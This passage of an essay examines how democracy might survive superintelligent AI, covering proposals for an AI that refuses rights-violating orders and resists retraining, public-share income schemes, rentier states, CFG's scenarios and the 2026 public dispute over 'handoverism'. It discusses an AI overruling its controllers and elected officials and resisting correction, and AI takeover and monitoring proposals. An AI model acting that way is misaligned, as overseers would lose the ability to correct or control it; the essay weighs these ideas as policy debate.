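The essay's other solution is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to violate people's rights. Such an AI could stop its own controller, so this solution could work no matter how far ahead of its rivals the AI was.

A small group would still decide how to train the AI. The essay suggests laws requiring developers to let auditors inspect their training and to teach their AI to value liberal democracy. These laws would have to be in place before developers became powerful enough to ignore them. If takeoff lasted only a few months, a legislature that waited for clear evidence of danger would probably act too late, and citizens would depend on whatever values the leading company had chosen for its AI.

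The AI would also have to resist attempts to change its commitment to democracy, since a would-be dictator would otherwise retrain it. But then nobody could correct a mistake in the original design, and the AI might block a better form of government that people wanted to adopt later. One reader suggested building an AI researcher that people can correct and asking it to design the permanent system. The reply was that people would then have to trust the AI researcher, which is the same problem one step earlier.

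Refusal is much less useful against gradual disempowerment, because every step could be legal. A parliament could cut payments to people without work one year and restrict protests the next, and a court might uphold both laws. An AI that refused only illegal orders would enforce them. If it also refused lawful orders that it expected to weaken democracy in the long run, it would be overruling elected politicians and in effect governing. A slow takeoff gives people more time to argue about which orders an AI should refuse, but it doesn't remove the dilemma.

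### Who receives the income from AI

If people can no longer earn wages, they could still live on a share of AI's profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying out this share through the government, as with Plan A's Citizen's Dividend, moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for their income, and officials could threaten to cut off their opponents.

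Owning shares would give people a stronger position than receiving an annual payment, because a government can end a payment by changing its budget but would have to confiscate shares. Shares with votes would also give citizens some say in what AI companies do. But property rights depend on courts and police to enforce them, so ownership offers little protection from someone who already controls a superintelligence.

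Ownership also takes time to spread. If a public fund received 2% of the remaining private shares in AI companies every year, the public would own 33% of the companies after 20 years, but only 4% after a two-year takeoff. A government that expected a fast takeoff would need to transfer a large stake at the beginning, while it could still make the companies comply.

Countries that live on natural resources, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of what happens when a government needs its taxpayers less. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a warning, because a government with oil money can become less responsive to its citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

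Some countries have stayed democratic despite their resource wealth. Norway was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds but has held regular elections since independence in 1966. In 2024, its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years, and the party gave up power. These cases show that resource wealth doesn't have to destroy democracy, especially if democratic institutions exist before the money arrives.

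These two cases are weaker evidence about AI, because both governments still rely on human officials, police and soldiers, and Norwegians also pay high taxes. An AI-run state might not need any of these people. Norway also had time to decide how to use the money, and created its oil fund in 1990, 21 years after the discovery. A fast takeoff would allow far less time.

### Futures sorted by speed and concentration

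The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, sorts possible futures by whether automated research leads quickly to fully autonomous AI or progress levels off, and by whether a single actor dominates AI development or many compete. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios with two endings each. In two of them, "Plateau" and "Big AI", AI still needs human help, and their four endings would affect democracy very differently.

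| Scenario and ending | Who has AI | Implications for democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: "A bright winter" | Almost everyone, often on their own devices | Intact, with years to adapt |
| Plateau: "Decentralised mayhem" | Almost everyone, including criminals | Intact but under strain |
| Big AI: "The agent economy" | A few companies | Weaker, because digital workers reduce people's bargaining power |
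| Big AI: "Silicon blackmail" | A few companies that even governments can't challenge | Largely lost |

In "A bright winter", a huge training run disappoints in 2027 and investors leave. Cheap open-source models remain, and the slower pace gives most people time to adjust. Neither argument against democracy's survival applies here, because nobody can defeat everyone else and the economy still needs workers.

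"Decentralised mayhem" begins with a successful training run. A rival company releases a powerful open model, and in December 2027 a research group removes its safeguards. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, transport companies and town governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of large models, and the EU gives a new cyber police force emergency powers. Small businesses have to pay companies with closed models for protection. Wide access leads back towards concentrated control of AI because governments and businesses weren't ready to defend themselves.

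In "Big AI", deepfake scandals push the United States towards restricting open models in 2027, and a few companies come to dominate. The outcome of "The agent economy" resembles an early stage of gradual disempowerment. "Silicon blackmail" resembles the loss of balance, although the companies' AI still needs human oversight. So slow progress alone doesn't protect democracy if too few people control the AI.

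Fast progress leaves too little time for the outcome in "A bright winter". If one company dominates, democracy could depend on the goodwill of a handful of people, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. If several compete, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. Democratic control is safest when progress is gradual, access is wide and defences against crime keep up. In a fast takeoff, democratic control would depend mostly on what governments and companies had arranged beforehand.

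### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI on purpose. Critics call support for this "handoverism".

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects this consensus, and in November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website as his own opinion. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* similarly says that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world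 affairs.

Ball argued that believers in this consensus have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This is good evidence that adoption is slow, but weaker evidence about what will happen when AI can do whole jobs without help. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run entirely by AI start to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

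*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who shares the belief in inevitability held by some of AI's critics. He expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason from examples such as self-driving cars that once AI is demonstrably safer than people, refusing to let it take over becomes irrational or even unethical. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

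Mills also collected earlier remarks in which Amodei said that society would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him saying that giving AI more freedom in such tasks "will save a lot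 of lives". He repeated that AI's role in building its successors may need limits, and added that some uses of AI may have to slow down so that workers have time to adapt.

His distinction answers the loss-of-balance argument better than it answers Kulveit and colleagues. AI could take over the tasks of soldiers, tax officials and factory workers one by one without anyone handing over the government. Together, these changes could still leave the government with little need for its citizens. Autonomous weapons are the hardest case because they replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

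Other executives have stated positions close to his. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Elon Musk, by contrast, expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", though he also supports technology that would connect human brains to computers.

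Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. Castro notes that Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagrees and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

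Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects to the project of replacing human workers with AI. Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, but nobody voted for this project, and Lovely thinks voters would reject it if asked. On this view, the undemocratic decision comes long before any superintelligence takes part in government.

Mowshowitz thinks executives who oppose a handover have no workable alternative, and that the only plan at least as good as a handover is not to build superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, to use monitoring and trustworthy AI to keep dangerous AI in check. Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the present course. His proposal would need a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.
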